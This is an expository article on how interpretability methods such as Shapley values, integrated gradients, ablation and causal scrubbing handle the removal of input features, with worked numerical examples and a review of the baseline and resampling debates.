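# Removing part of an input: how attribution, ablation, causal scrubbing and reward decomposition fill the gap

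## What it means to remove part of an input

Removing part of an input is a way to explain what a machine-learning model does. A researcher runs the model on an input, runs it again with one part removed, and treats the change in the output as a measure of that part's contribution. The part may be a word in a sentence, a patch of an image, a column in a table of patient records or, inside the model, the output of one component. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) connects this reasoning to the method of difference in John Stuart Mill's work on scientific induction, which compares a case where a factor is present with an otherwise identical case where it is absent.

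Removing part of an input is difficult because a trained model needs a value in every position. The model is a function f that turns a full list of values x = (x1, …, xd) into an output. A convolutional network, for instance, a common design for image recognition, needs an unbroken grid of pixels. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) point out in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* that nobody can leave a "hole" in the grid for the network to ignore. Anyone who wants to know what the model would do without part of its input must therefore replace that part with something else. A removal rule is the stated procedure for choosing the replacement.

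Replacing an input with zero still gives the model a meaningful value. A pixel set to 0 is black, and a 0 in a yes/no column means "no". Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, show that the result can depend on an arbitrary choice of coding. Their example is a linear model with inputs for height, weight and gender. If the data code men as 0, filling the gender column with zero changes nothing for a male subject, so being male gets a contribution of 0. If the data code men as 1, and the model's coefficients change to keep every prediction the same, being male gets a contribution of −10. Filling the column with its mean instead describes a person who is half female and half male. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), an audit of explanation methods for high-stakes decisions, adds that tabular data rarely has a neutral reference point.

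Some models can represent a missing input. If developers blank out random features during training and always write 0 in their place, the model can learn to treat 0 as "missing". Covert and colleagues distinguish this from writing 0 into a model whose training data contained 0 only as a measured value. Vision transformers, which process an image as a set of separate patches, can run with some patches left out. Most models were not trained with blanked features and cannot run with part of the input left out.

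### The set function and the three choices

Let D be the set of all d features and S the subset that the researcher keeps. The set function v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have their actual values and a removal rule fills in the rest. So v(D) is the ordinary output f(x), and v(∅) is the output when the rule fills in every feature. The original model defines only v(D). The other 2^d − 1 values are undefined until someone chooses a removal rule, which is why Chen and colleagues write that machine-learning models are not games of this kind "by default".

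Covert and colleagues require that the result after filling not depend on the removed values. If two inputs agree on every feature in S, the model must give the same output for both when only S is kept. Some well-known methods break this condition. Blurring a region of a photograph removes fine detail but leaves large shapes, such as a mountain, easy to recognise. LIME, a popular method that fits a simple additive model to the outputs from many inputs with parts removed, replaces a removed categorical value in a table with a different one. A yes/no feature has only one other value, so the replacement reveals the original.

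Covert and colleagues sort 26 explanation methods by three choices: the removal rule, the model behaviour under study, and the summary. The behaviour might be the prediction or the size of the model's error, on one input or over a whole dataset. The summary condenses a very large number of v(S) values into something a person can read, usually either an attribution, which is a score for each feature, or a short list of the features that matter most.

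Occlusion, one of the simplest of these methods, shows how the choices come apart. It sets a patch of an image to zero, looks at the prediction, and reports the drop from removing that patch alone. Three other methods each differ from occlusion in a single choice:

- PredDiff draws the missing patch from values that fit its surroundings, where occlusion uses zeros.
- CXPlain looks at the model's error, where occlusion looks at its prediction.
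- RISE removes many random sets of patches and averages the predictions in which a given patch survived, where occlusion removes one patch at a time.

Any removal rule can be combined with any behaviour and any summary, and Covert and colleagues built more than 60 new methods by recombining them. But the summary only processes numbers that the removal rule has already produced, so careful averaging cannot repair a v(S) that came from a meaningless input.

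### The Shapley value

The most common summary among the 26 methods is the Shapley value, which comes from a 1953 paper by Lloyd Shapley on dividing the proceeds of a joint effort. Chen and colleagues explain it with a company whose profit v(S) depends on which employees S turn up that day. Suppose the employees arrive one at a time in random order, and each gets credit for the rise in profit at the moment of arrival. The same person may add a lot by arriving early and nothing by arriving late, or the reverse. The Shapley value is that person's average credit over all possible orders of arrival:

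φᵢ(v) = Σ over all S ⊆ D∖{i} of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The second bracket is the marginal contribution of feature i to the set S. The first is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i in a random order: there are |S|! ways to arrange the features that come before, (d − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange those that come after, and d! orders in total. With two features the formula shrinks to the average of two steps. For feature 2 it is

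φ₂ = ½ [ v({2}) − v(∅) ] + ½ [ v({1,2}) − v({1}) ].

Shapley proved that no other division satisfies four conditions together: the shares add up to v(D) − v(∅); features that contribute equally to every set get equal shares; a feature that never changes v gets nothing; and if v is the sum of two games, each share is the sum of the shares in the two. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, gives the short proof. In a game whose value is 1 if every member of some group T is present and 0 otherwise, the conditions force each member of T to get 1/|T| and everybody else to get 0. Every set function with v(∅) = 0 is a weighted sum of such games, so its shares follow from theirs.

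This uniqueness is the usual reason for preferring the Shapley value, but it is easy to overinterpret. The theorem establishes how to divide v, not how to define it. Two researchers who use the same formula on the same model with different removal rules are dividing different quantities, and the theorem provides no basis for choosing between their results.

An exact calculation also quickly becomes impractical, because it needs v for all 2^d subsets, which is more than a million at 20 features. Sarpong and Commey put the limit of exact evaluation at about 20 features for models in general. Beyond that, software typically samples orders of arrival or subsets and estimates the average.

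### Four removal rules

Four rules recur in the literature, under different names in different fields. In the table, "kept" means the actual values of the features in S.

| Removal rule | What fills the gap | v(S) | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | The number 0 | f(kept, 0) | Zero baseline, zero ablation |
| Mean | The feature's average over a dataset | f(kept, average) | Mean baseline, mean ablation |
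| Independent resampling | The value from a randomly drawn other input, whatever the kept features are | Average of f(kept, drawn value) over all draws | Marginal or interventional removal, resample ablation |
| Conditional resampling | A value drawn from those that are plausible given the kept features | Average of f over inputs that match the kept features | Conditional or observational removal |

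The zero and mean rules both use a baseline, a single fixed input whose values replace the missing ones. The two resampling rules fill in the missing values many times and average the outputs. Sarpong and Commey note that independent and conditional resampling give the same result only when the features are statistically independent, which real features seldom are.

### A worked example

Suppose a model has two yes/no features, x1 and x2, and outputs 1 if x1 + x2 is greater than 1.2 and 0 otherwise. In the data, both features are 1 in 40% of cases, both are 0 in 40%, only x1 is 1 in 10%, and only x2 is 1 in 10%. Each feature therefore equals 1 in half of the cases, and the two agree in 80%. On the input (1,1), the sum is 2, so the model outputs 1. How much of that output is due to x2?

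Replacing x2 with zero gives the model (1,0). The sum is 1, which is below 1.2, so the output is 0 and the drop is 1. This number is right for a researcher who wants to compare this case with one where x1 is the same and x2 is absent in the everyday sense, as a doctor might compare a patient who has two symptoms with a patient who has only one. It depends completely on 0 being the right value to compare with. If the input to explain had been (1,0), replacing x2 with zero would change nothing and x2 would get no credit, even though the output is 0 because x2 is 0. Chen and colleagues describe the same problem in images, where a pixel that matches the baseline cannot get any credit.

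Replacing x2 with its mean, 0.5, gives the model the input (1, 0.5). The sum is 1.5, so the output stays at 1 and the drop is 0. This correctly describes the formula at that point, but x2 is always 0 or 1 in the data. The drop can therefore depend on details of the model that don't affect its output on any real input. For example, real inputs add up to 0, 1 or 2, so raising the threshold to 1.6 would leave the output on all of them unchanged, but the drop would become 1.

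Independent resampling draws x2 from the whole dataset, ignoring that x1 is 1. The draw gives 1 with probability 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5, and the output stays at 1. Otherwise the draw gives 0 and the output falls to 0. The average output and the average drop are both 0.5, though no single draw produces a drop of 0.5. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of how language models compensate for disabled components, explains that mean ablation inserts the average activation, while resampling averages the effects of different replacements. The two methods give the same result for a linear model, but they differ here because the model has a threshold.

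The figure of 0.5 measures how much the calculation depends on x2 when its value is replaced at random. Chen and colleagues stress that this intervention changes the model's input and need not resemble any change in the world. It can also give the model rare combinations of features. Half of the draws here produce (1,0), whereas among real cases with x1 = 1 only one in five has x2 = 0. If the two features always agreed in the data, half of the draws would still produce (1,0), an input that the model never receives in normal use. Such inputs are off-distribution, and training has not tested what the model does with them.

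Conditional resampling draws x2 only from cases where x1 is 1. Those cases make up 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 of the data, and x2 is 1 in 0.4 / 0.5 = 80% of them, so the average output is 0.8 and the average drop is 0.2. This drop measures what x2 adds for someone who already knows that x1 is 1. They should expect an output of 0.8, and learning that x2 is also 1 raises this to 1. The drop is small because x2 is usually 1 when x1 is 1. The model still depends strongly on x2, since its outputs on (1,1) and (1,0) differ as much as any two of its outputs can.

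Most of this doesn't show in the Shapley values for the same model. The table gives the values that go into the formula. Since the two features play identical roles, v({2}) equals v({1}). For v(∅), both resampling rules draw x1 and x2 together from the data, and the output is 1 in 40% of cases.

| Removal rule | v(∅) | v({1}) | v({1,2}) | Drop from removing x2 | Shapley value of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
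| Zero | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Mean | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Independent resampling | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Conditional resampling | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The zero and mean rules give opposite answers about removing x2 but assign it the same Shapley value, 0.5. The two features are interchangeable, so they must split v({1,2}) − v(∅) equally, and that total is 1 under both rules. Under the zero rule, x2 contributes 0 if it is added first and 1 if it is added second, so both features appear necessary. Under the mean rule, it contributes 1 if added first and 0 if added second, so either feature appears sufficient by itself. The resampling rules show a smaller reversal, with x2 contributing 0.1 if added first and 0.5 if added second under independent resampling, but 0.4 and 0.2 under conditional resampling. A report that gave only the Shapley values would hide these differences.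 In a case this symmetric, agreement between two rules on the final score is no evidence that the choice of rule didn't matter.

### The same gap in four fields

Covert and colleagues observe that the method works for any function that accepts missing inputs, including a hidden layer of a neural network. When a network runs, it computes intermediate numbers, called activations, each of which is an input to later steps. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, the main components are attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and blocks called MLPs, which process each position separately. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) explain that each component reads from a shared channel, the residual stream, and adds its output back to it. A circuit is a subset of the components and the connections between them that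 researchers claim is enough for a given behaviour, such as copying a word from earlier in the text. Ablation means replacing a component's activation to see what the component does. *MinShap* (2026) uses the same notation for ablation as for inputs, letting S be a set of heads, blocks or circuits and setting the output of every unit outside S to zero.

When Jain and colleagues blacked out patches of a photograph of a flatworm, ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, classified it as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were black. This happened whether or not the patches were important. The crossword answer is understandable, since a grid of black squares looks like a crossword. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a more worrying case with brain scans, in which blacking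 out irrelevant patches changed a classifier's prediction from "tumor" to "healthy" even though the tumor was still visible.

An attention head has no setting for "absent" either. Zero ablation removes its contribution to the residual stream, but the later layers were trained on streams that included that contribution. *The Hydra Effect* describes zeros as typically off-distribution for networks trained without randomly skipped layers. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, list mean and resampled values among the alternatives and propose another, a constant tuned to reduce performance as little as possible. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitKIT*, a software library for this kind of work, warn that changing the ablation rule can reverse the ranking of methods for finding circuits.

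Causal scrubbing, which Redwood Research introduced in 2022, tests a hypothesis about what the parts of a network do by replacing activations in ways that should make no difference if the hypothesis is true. Connections outside the hypothesised circuit take their values from randomly sampled inputs, as *Causal Abstraction* (2023) explains, which is independent resampling. Replacements for parts with a stated role are more restricted. In an example from *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), if the hypothesis is that a node detects whether a number is even, its activation on an even number may be replaced with its activation on any other even number. A researcher who hypothesised that x2 was unimportant in the two-feature model would replace it with random draws, see the output on (1,1) fall by 0.5 on average, and have to reject the hypothesis. If they replaced x2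 with its mean instead, the same false hypothesis would pass on that input.

A reward model scores a response to a prompt, and developers train it on human preferences between pairs of responses. To find out how much of a score is due to the response alone, a researcher has to remove the prompt. Replacing it with an empty prompt still gives the model a prompt, and an unusual one. Replacing it with a prompt from an unrelated conversation makes a good answer irrelevant, so the score may fall for a reason that has little to do with the quality of the response. Conditional resampling, which draws only from prompts that could plausibly have led to the response, avoids this mismatch. But if a response begins by restating its question, hardly any prompt except the original fits it, so conditional resampling removes almost nothing.

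## Reference inputs in gradient-based attribution

Gradient-based attribution scores features without removing them one at a time. The gradient of f with respect to feature i, written ∂f/∂xᵢ, is the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes slightly. Standard software finds the gradients for all features in a single backward pass through the network, which takes far less computation than running the model on many subsets of features. The question of what to put in the gap can still arise, even though every feature stays in place. Integrated gradients, a widely used method of this kind, needs a baseline, and some other methods assume one implicitly.

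### From gradients to integrated gradients

A gradient alone is a poor measure of importance because a network's output often levels off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 for larger x. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so x gets no credit, even though increasing x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

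Their solution, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a path from a baseline x′ to the actual input x. The path is a straight line:

γ(α) = x′ + α(x − x′), with α running from 0 to 1.

At α = 0 the model receives the baseline, at α = 1 it receives the actual input, and at α = 0.5 every feature is halfway between the two. As α grows, feature i changes at the constant rate xᵢ − x′ᵢ. By the chain rule, the output therefore changes at the rate

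df(γ(α))/dα = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ, with the gradients taken at γ(α).

Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives the total change in the output, f(x) − f(x′). The right side splits into one term for each feature, and that term is the feature's attribution:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(γ(α)) dα.

A feature's credit is its change from the baseline multiplied by its average gradient along the path. For any baseline, the credits add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. In the example that levels off, the gradient is 1 in the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 in the second half. The average is ½ and the change in x is 2, so x gets a credit of 1. In practice, software averages the gradient over evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5% of the exact total.

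Integrated gradients is a different calculation from a Shapley value, even with the same baseline. It moves all the features together along a straight path, while a Shapley value uses inputs in which each feature has either its actual or its baseline value. Sundararajan and colleagues compare the two on a function that outputs the smaller of x1 and x2, with baseline (0,0) and input (1,3). Integrated gradients gives x1 all the credit because x1 is always the smaller along the straight path. The Shapley value gives each feature half. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

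They also prove that, among methods that follow a single path, only the straight line always gives equal credit to two features with identical roles and values. Sarpong and Commey caution that such uniqueness results assume a class of methods fixed in advance. None of these results determines which baseline x′ to use. The choice matters because the credits add up to f(x) − f(x′), so integrated gradients explains why the output is f(x) rather than f(x′).

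### How a change of baseline reverses a ranking

A model that multiplies its two features, f(x1, x2) = x1 × x2, outputs 6 for the input (2,3). Its gradient with respect to x1 is x2, and its gradient with respect to x2 is x1.

From the baseline (1,0), x1 rises by 1 and x2 rises by 3. Both average 1.5 along the path, so x1 gets 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 and x2 gets 3 × 1.5 = 4.5. From the baseline (0,1), each feature rises by 2. Here x1 averages 1 and x2 averages 2, so x1 gets 2 × 2 = 4 and x2 gets 2 × 1 = 2.

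| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Credit to x1 | Credit to x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| (1,0) | 0 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| (0,1) | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| (2,0) | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Every row has the same model, input and total of 6, but x2's attribution is three times x1's in the second row and half of x1's in the third.

### The blind spot

In the last row, x1 has the same value in the input and the baseline, so the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is 0 and x1 gets an attribution of 0 whatever its gradient. But x1 clearly matters to this model, because setting it to 0 would reduce the output from 6 to 0.

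*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows that when the baseline is a black image, black pixels get no credit, so the attribution for a photograph of a killer whale leaves out the black parts of the whale. A baseline of any other single colour has the same effect on pixels of that colour. The paper also describes a medical model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If a patient's recorded level is 0 and the baseline is all zeros, blood sugar gets no credit for the prediction of high risk, although a level of 0 would be fatal.

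Features close to the baseline can lose credit too. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) applied integrated gradients to a model of the Lorenz-63 system, three equations whose solution circles around two lobes. With the system's mean state as the baseline, all three variables got little credit around the centre of the pattern, as expected for inputs close to the mean.

### Methods with a hidden zero

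Some methods don't require the user to choose a baseline. Gradient-times-input multiplies each feature by its gradient at the actual input, xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ. Because xᵢ = xᵢ − 0, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, interpret this as an implicit comparison with zero. Unlike integrated gradients, the method uses only the gradient at the end of the path from baseline to input, so its credits may not sum to the change in output. In the multiplication example, it gives each feature 6, for a total of 12, when the output is 6.

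They show why multiplying the gradient by the input matters with a model of an investor's capital in ten years, C = 1.05·x1 + 10·x2. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second investment. If the investor has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, gradient-times-input gives $105,000 and $10,000, which makes the first more important. These credits compare the investor with somebody who invested nothing. If the comparison were with somebody who put $100,000 into the first investment and nothing into the second, the credits would be $0 and $10,000.

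The zero reference in layer-wise relevance propagation is less obvious. The method passes the output score backwards through the network, giving each unit a share in proportion to what it fed into the next layer. Ancona and colleagues prove that a common version of the method equals the input times a modified gradient, in which the ratio h(z)/z replaces the slope of each nonlinear function h. If h(0) = 0, this ratio is the average slope of h between 0 and z. DeepLIFT, a related method with an explicit baseline, uses the average slope between z and the value z takes when the input is the baseline. The two methods give identical results if DeepLIFT's baseline is zero, the network adds no constants and every h(0) is 0.

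In such a network an input of zeros also produces an output of exactly zero, and Ancona and colleagues found that the output is often near zero in other networks. They therefore call zero "reasonable, although arbitrary". What zero represents depends on how the developer scales the data. Sundararajan and colleagues used images in which 0 is black. Ancona and colleagues scaled handwritten digits so that the background is −1 and the pen strokes are 1, which makes 0 a grey midway between the two.

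### Alternatives to the black image

Sturmfels and colleagues considered four other baselines for images:

- The maximum-distance baseline sets every pixel as far as possible from its actual value. This removes the blind spot, but the result contains a lot of information about the original image, so it hardly represents absence.
- In a blurred copy of the image, pixels that resemble their neighbours barely change, so they get little credit.
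- Uniform noise gives each pixel a random value. Some pixels will land close to their actual values by chance and lose their credit.
- Gaussian noise adds random changes to the actual image, with the same risk.

Averaging the results over many random baselines removes these accidents. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, draw the baselines from the training data and call the method expected gradients:

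EGᵢ = average of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)), over random training examples x′ and random α between 0 and 1.

Each draw picks one training example and one point on the path, so the method needs no separate integral for every baseline. The credits add up to f(x) minus the model's average output over the training data. A black pixel can now get credit, because most training images have some other colour in that position. Erion and colleagues compared the method with integrated gradients on 18 benchmark scores for synthetic data, and it did better on 17, though often by a small margin, such as 3.731 against 3.667 on the first.

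Averaging over baselines still requires choosing a distribution, and it can hide disagreement between them. If half of the baselines drawn in the multiplication example were (1,0) and half were (0,1), x1 would get 2.75 and x2 would get 3.25. The two features would look almost equally important, although the two baselines used separately give clear and opposite rankings.

Sturmfels and colleagues compared baselines on 1,000 images that Inception V4, an image classifier, had labelled correctly. They removed the pixels given the most credit and measured how fast the model's score for the right label fell. Baselines from the training data and uniform noise did best on most of these tests. The blurred baseline did equally well when pixels were also removed by blurring, so part of its success may come from using the same blurring in both the baseline and the test. When the researchers removed a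 box around the centre of each attribution map, all the baselines did about the same, only slightly better than random scores. They did not name a best baseline.

They also warned against choosing the baseline whose maps look most convincing. In one test, they altered images of handwritten digits so that the brightness of the top left corner revealed the correct answer, and the network relied heavily on that corner. Expected gradients correctly highlighted the corner, but a simple edge detector, which did not use the network at all, produced a more natural-looking map by outlining the digit.

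Work from 2026 confirms that the choice of baseline matters, but it has not produced a general ranking of baselines. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) tested 500 photographs on ResNet18, a convolutional network. On a measure where higher is better, ordinary integrated gradients scored 0.156 with a black baseline, 0.272 with the mean colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy. The paper's own method replaces the straight line with a path that adds coarse structure before fine detail, and its scores varied less with the baseline, from 0.314 to 0.345. The baseline could still change which method scored higher. The new method scored above another method, GIG, with a black baseline (0.345 to 0.254), but slightly below it with the mean colour (0.325 to 0.332).

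*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) tested another variant on two image models, ResNet101 and EVA-02. Constant baselines gave results close to those for black on most measures. Uniform noise reduced the overlap between the attribution and the object by 31% on EVA-02, but gave the best overlap of any baseline on ResNet101. A baseline's success on one network is therefore weak evidence that it will work on another. Overlap is also an imperfect target, since a model may legitimately use the background. Sundararajan and colleagues mention a cabbage butterfly whose leaf also got credit.

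### Language models

A language model converts each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers called an embedding. Integrated gradients works on the embeddings because there is nothing halfway between two words. Sundararajan and colleagues recommended a baseline of all zeros. They reasoned that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so an embedding of zero would represent no importance at all. They acknowledged that no actual text has an embedding of zero.

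Researchers still use several conventions:

- *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) used zero embeddings to find which words lead Phi-3 models to classify a prompt as a test.
- *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) replaced the user's words with a padding token, which normally fills unused positions, and replaced the accompanying picture with a black one.
- *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025), for one of its methods, set every token's identification number to 0. This inserts whichever token comes first in the model's vocabulary.
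- *XU-RS* (2026) applied expected gradients with real medical exam questions as baselines, cut or padded to the length of the prompt.

Tests of these choices have given conflicting results. In *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025) compared four baselines on a model that scores how strongly a text expresses goal-directed action. Zero, padding and average embeddings performed about equally well, and the mask token, which stands for a hidden word, was consistently worst. They chose zero partly because the model's output was generally lowest with that baseline.

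In *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) trained a small network to recognise correctly nested brackets, so they knew which pairs of brackets had to interact. They scored pairs with an extension of integrated gradients and measured how well the scores identified the known interactions, on a scale where 1 is perfect and random scores get about 0.5. A zero baseline reached 0.591, while swapping each bracket for one of the other type reached 0.837. The swap preserves the nesting, but ordinary language has no obvious equivalent. They also tested RoBERTa, a larger model trained on ordinary text, using grammatical links between words as the standard. There, a zero baseline reached 0.577 and a padding baseline 0.516.

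For models that generate text, *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) reports that a zero baseline assigned too much influence to the earliest tokens and obscured "Columbia", the word that decided the meaning in its example. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, argue that such models never learn to treat zeros or padding as missing information. Their own model, Steerling-8B, learns to fill in masked tokens, so its mask embedding has a learned meaning of "no information at this position", which is a better reason to use it as a baseline than convention. They also describe the whole path from the mask to the word as made up of states that the model was trained on, but training covers only the two ends, not the embeddings in between.

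### Is any baseline neutral?

Sundararajan and colleagues argued that most deep networks have a natural baseline, such as a black image, at which the prediction is neutral. They proposed checking that the network's output at the baseline is near zero and that the baseline contains no signal.

An output near zero is not enough to make an input a good baseline, as "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" acknowledges. A tiny change to a picture of a microscope can make a network give it a score of zero for "elephant", but the picture is still full of detail. The four baselines in the multiplication example all give an output of exactly 0, yet they divide the credit in four different ways. Sometimes no input can pass the test for every output. For example, if a model's probabilities for two classes add up to 1, at least one of them is always 0.5 or more.

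The second test depends on what counts as a signal. A person sees no objects in a black image, but black regions can be evidence for a killer whale. Sundararajan and colleagues accept that a pure-noise image also contains no objects, so this test does not pick out one baseline either. Chen and colleagues conclude that a neutral baseline may not exist. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025), which explains how models classify microscope slides of tissue, adds that a baseline made by averaging a dataset leans towards the more common class.

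A baseline does not have to be neutral if the user chooses it as a contrast and states it. For a slide with a tumour, *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* takes its baseline from slides without one, so the attribution explains what distinguishes the slide from healthy tissue. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* also considers an explicit baseline an advantage, because it makes the question explicit. On this view, the method is right to give no attribution to a feature that matches the baseline, since a value that both inputs share cannot explain why their outputs differ. But it is wrong to report that the feature did not matter without stating the contrast. For example, a doctor who wants to know whether low blood sugar put a patient at risk should compare the patient with someone whose level is healthy.

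A contrast can be stated explicitly and still not be sensible. According to the geoscience study, a mean state may be a poor baseline if the system never reaches it. The path between the baseline and the input can also be a problem. An input halfway between a tumour and healthy tissue may be off-distribution even when both ends are real, and the gradients there still count towards the score.

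## Independent or conditional resampling of features

Researchers who average over many replacements don't have to defend a single baseline, but they still have to decide which replacements to draw. Independent resampling ignores the kept features, while conditional resampling draws only values that fit them. The disagreement between them grew out of SHAP, a popular package for calculating Shapley values. Its creators, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, defined v(S) by conditional resampling in 2017, but their software used independent resampling as an approximation because conditional resampling is hard to compute.

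Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argued in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that the approximation was itself the right definition, and that attempts to bring the software closer to the original definition made it worse. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) argued the opposite in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*.

### A copied feature

Janzing and colleagues argue from a small example in which the model is f(x1, x2) = x1, so its output doesn't depend on x2. In the data, x2 always equals x1. Suppose both are 1 in half of the cases and −1 in the other half, and the input to explain is (1,1). The output is 1 and the average output is 0, so the two Shapley values must add up to 1.

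| Removal rule | v(∅) | v({1}) | v({2}) | v({1,2}) | Shapley value of x1 | Shapley value of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent resampling | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Conditional resampling | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The rules differ only in v({2}), the output when x2 is kept and x1 is removed. Independent resampling draws x1 at random, so the output is equally likely to be 1 or −1 and averages 0. Conditional resampling draws x1 only from cases where x2 is 1. In those cases x1 is also 1, so the average output is 1. Under conditional resampling, the Shapley value of x2 is therefore ½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0.5.

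A score of 0 for x2 is correct in the sense that changing x2 alone never changes the output. A score equal to that of x1 is also correct, in the sense that a person who knows only x2 can predict the output perfectly. But if a researcher removes one feature at a time without averaging over orders, conditional resampling makes x1 appear not to matter, even though it is the only feature the model uses, because removing x1 reduces the output by v({1,2}) − v({2}) = 0.

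### The case for independent resampling

Janzing and colleagues assume that an explanation should describe how a program's output depends on the numbers that go into it. They distinguish a real feature, such as a patient's weight, from the number entered for it. Weight and blood pressure may influence each other in the patient, but changing the number for weight doesn't change the number for blood pressure. The inputs cause the program's output, regardless of what causes what in the world.

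Their next premise is that measuring the effect of a cause requires setting it, not just observing it. Someone who observes that x1 is 1 learns something about the features that usually go with it, but someone who sets x1 to 1 does not, so the other features should keep the distribution they would have had anyway. This gives independent resampling, which draws all the removed features from one case, so they remain dependent on each other but not on the kept features.

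Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, add a requirement called Dummy, which says that a feature the model does not use should get a score of zero. Shapley's theorem guarantees a zero only for a feature that never changes the set function v, and x2 does change v under conditional resampling. They also trained a linear model to predict diabetes progression from ten features. The model gave a non-zero weight to only three, but conditional resampling gave non-zero scores to the other seven as well. In a fairness audit, such a score could suggest that a model uses a feature that its developers had left out.

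Conditional scores can also move in the wrong direction. In another of their examples, f = 100·x1 + x2, and the data contain three equally common cases: (1,1), (1,0) and (0,1). Going from (1,0) to (1,1) raises the output from 100 to 101, but the Shapley value of x2 falls from 16.1 to −7.9. This happens because x2 = 0 occurs only with x1 = 1, which adds 100 to the output, while x2 = 1 occurs equally often with x1 = 0 and x1 = 1.

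The experiments by Janzing and colleagues support independent resampling less than their argument does. They used linear models and took each feature's coefficient, multiplied by the feature's distance from its mean, as the correct attribution. Independent resampling came much closer to this standard than conditional resampling did. But independent resampling computes exactly this product for a linear model, apart from sampling error, so conditional resampling could not have done better.

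### The case for conditional resampling

Frye and colleagues argue that an explanation should depend only on what a model does with inputs that can occur. Two models that always give the same output on such inputs should then get the same explanation. In the copied-feature example, three different formulas match on every real case:

| Model | Independent resampling (x1, x2) | Conditional resampling (x1, x2) |
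|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| x2 | 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| 11·x1 − 10·x2 | 11, −10 | 0.5, 0.5 |

A developer could not determine which formula the model has learned from any amount of data of this kind. Which formula it learns depends on the training algorithm, and so do the independent scores. A defender of independent resampling would consider this dependence correct because the three programs are different. Frye and colleagues consider the differences irrelevant because they appear only on inputs that never arise.

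Many models estimate the probability of an outcome given all the features, so Covert and colleagues propose reading v(S) as an estimate of that probability given only the features in S. For these estimates to be consistent, the estimate before learning x1 must equal the average of the estimates after learning it.

Resampling features independently can go wrong in the two-feature model from the first section, which outputs 1 only when both features are 1. Under independent resampling, v({1}) is 0.5 if x1 is 1 and 0 if x1 is 0. Each value occurs half of the time, so the average is 0.25, but v(∅) is 0.4. Under conditional resampling, the two values are 0.8 and 0, which average to 0.4.

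Covert and colleagues prove that, for any given distribution of the features, conditional resampling from that distribution is the only removal rule that obeys the laws of probability. But the distribution need not be the real one. A fixed baseline satisfies the same laws for an imaginary population in which every case equals the baseline. Similarly, Sundararajan and Najmi prove that, for any baseline, conditional resampling under some invented distribution gives scores arbitrarily close to the baseline's Shapley values. The laws of probability are therefore a reason to resample conditionally from the actual data only if v(S) is meant to forecast actual cases. Janzing and colleagues want v(S) to measure the effect of an intervention on a program, which doesn't have to behave like a forecast.

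Suppose the model is optimal, so that f(x) is the true probability p(y | x) of the outcome y. Averaging f(x) over all cases that match the kept features then gives v(S) = p(y | kept features), the best possible forecast from those features alone. Up to a constant, log v(S) measures how much knowing the kept features reduces the surprise of the outcome. The average of this reduction over the data is the mutual information between the kept features and the outcome. In the copied-feature example, x1 and x2 each carry one bit of information about the output, and together they still carry one bit.

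Frye and colleagues checked this interpretation on a survey of drug use. They trained one model to predict from ten yes/no answers whether a person had taken LSD. Then they trained a separate model for each of the 1,024 subsets of the ten answers and measured how much each answer improved accuracy. These improvements agreed with the first model's conditional scores.

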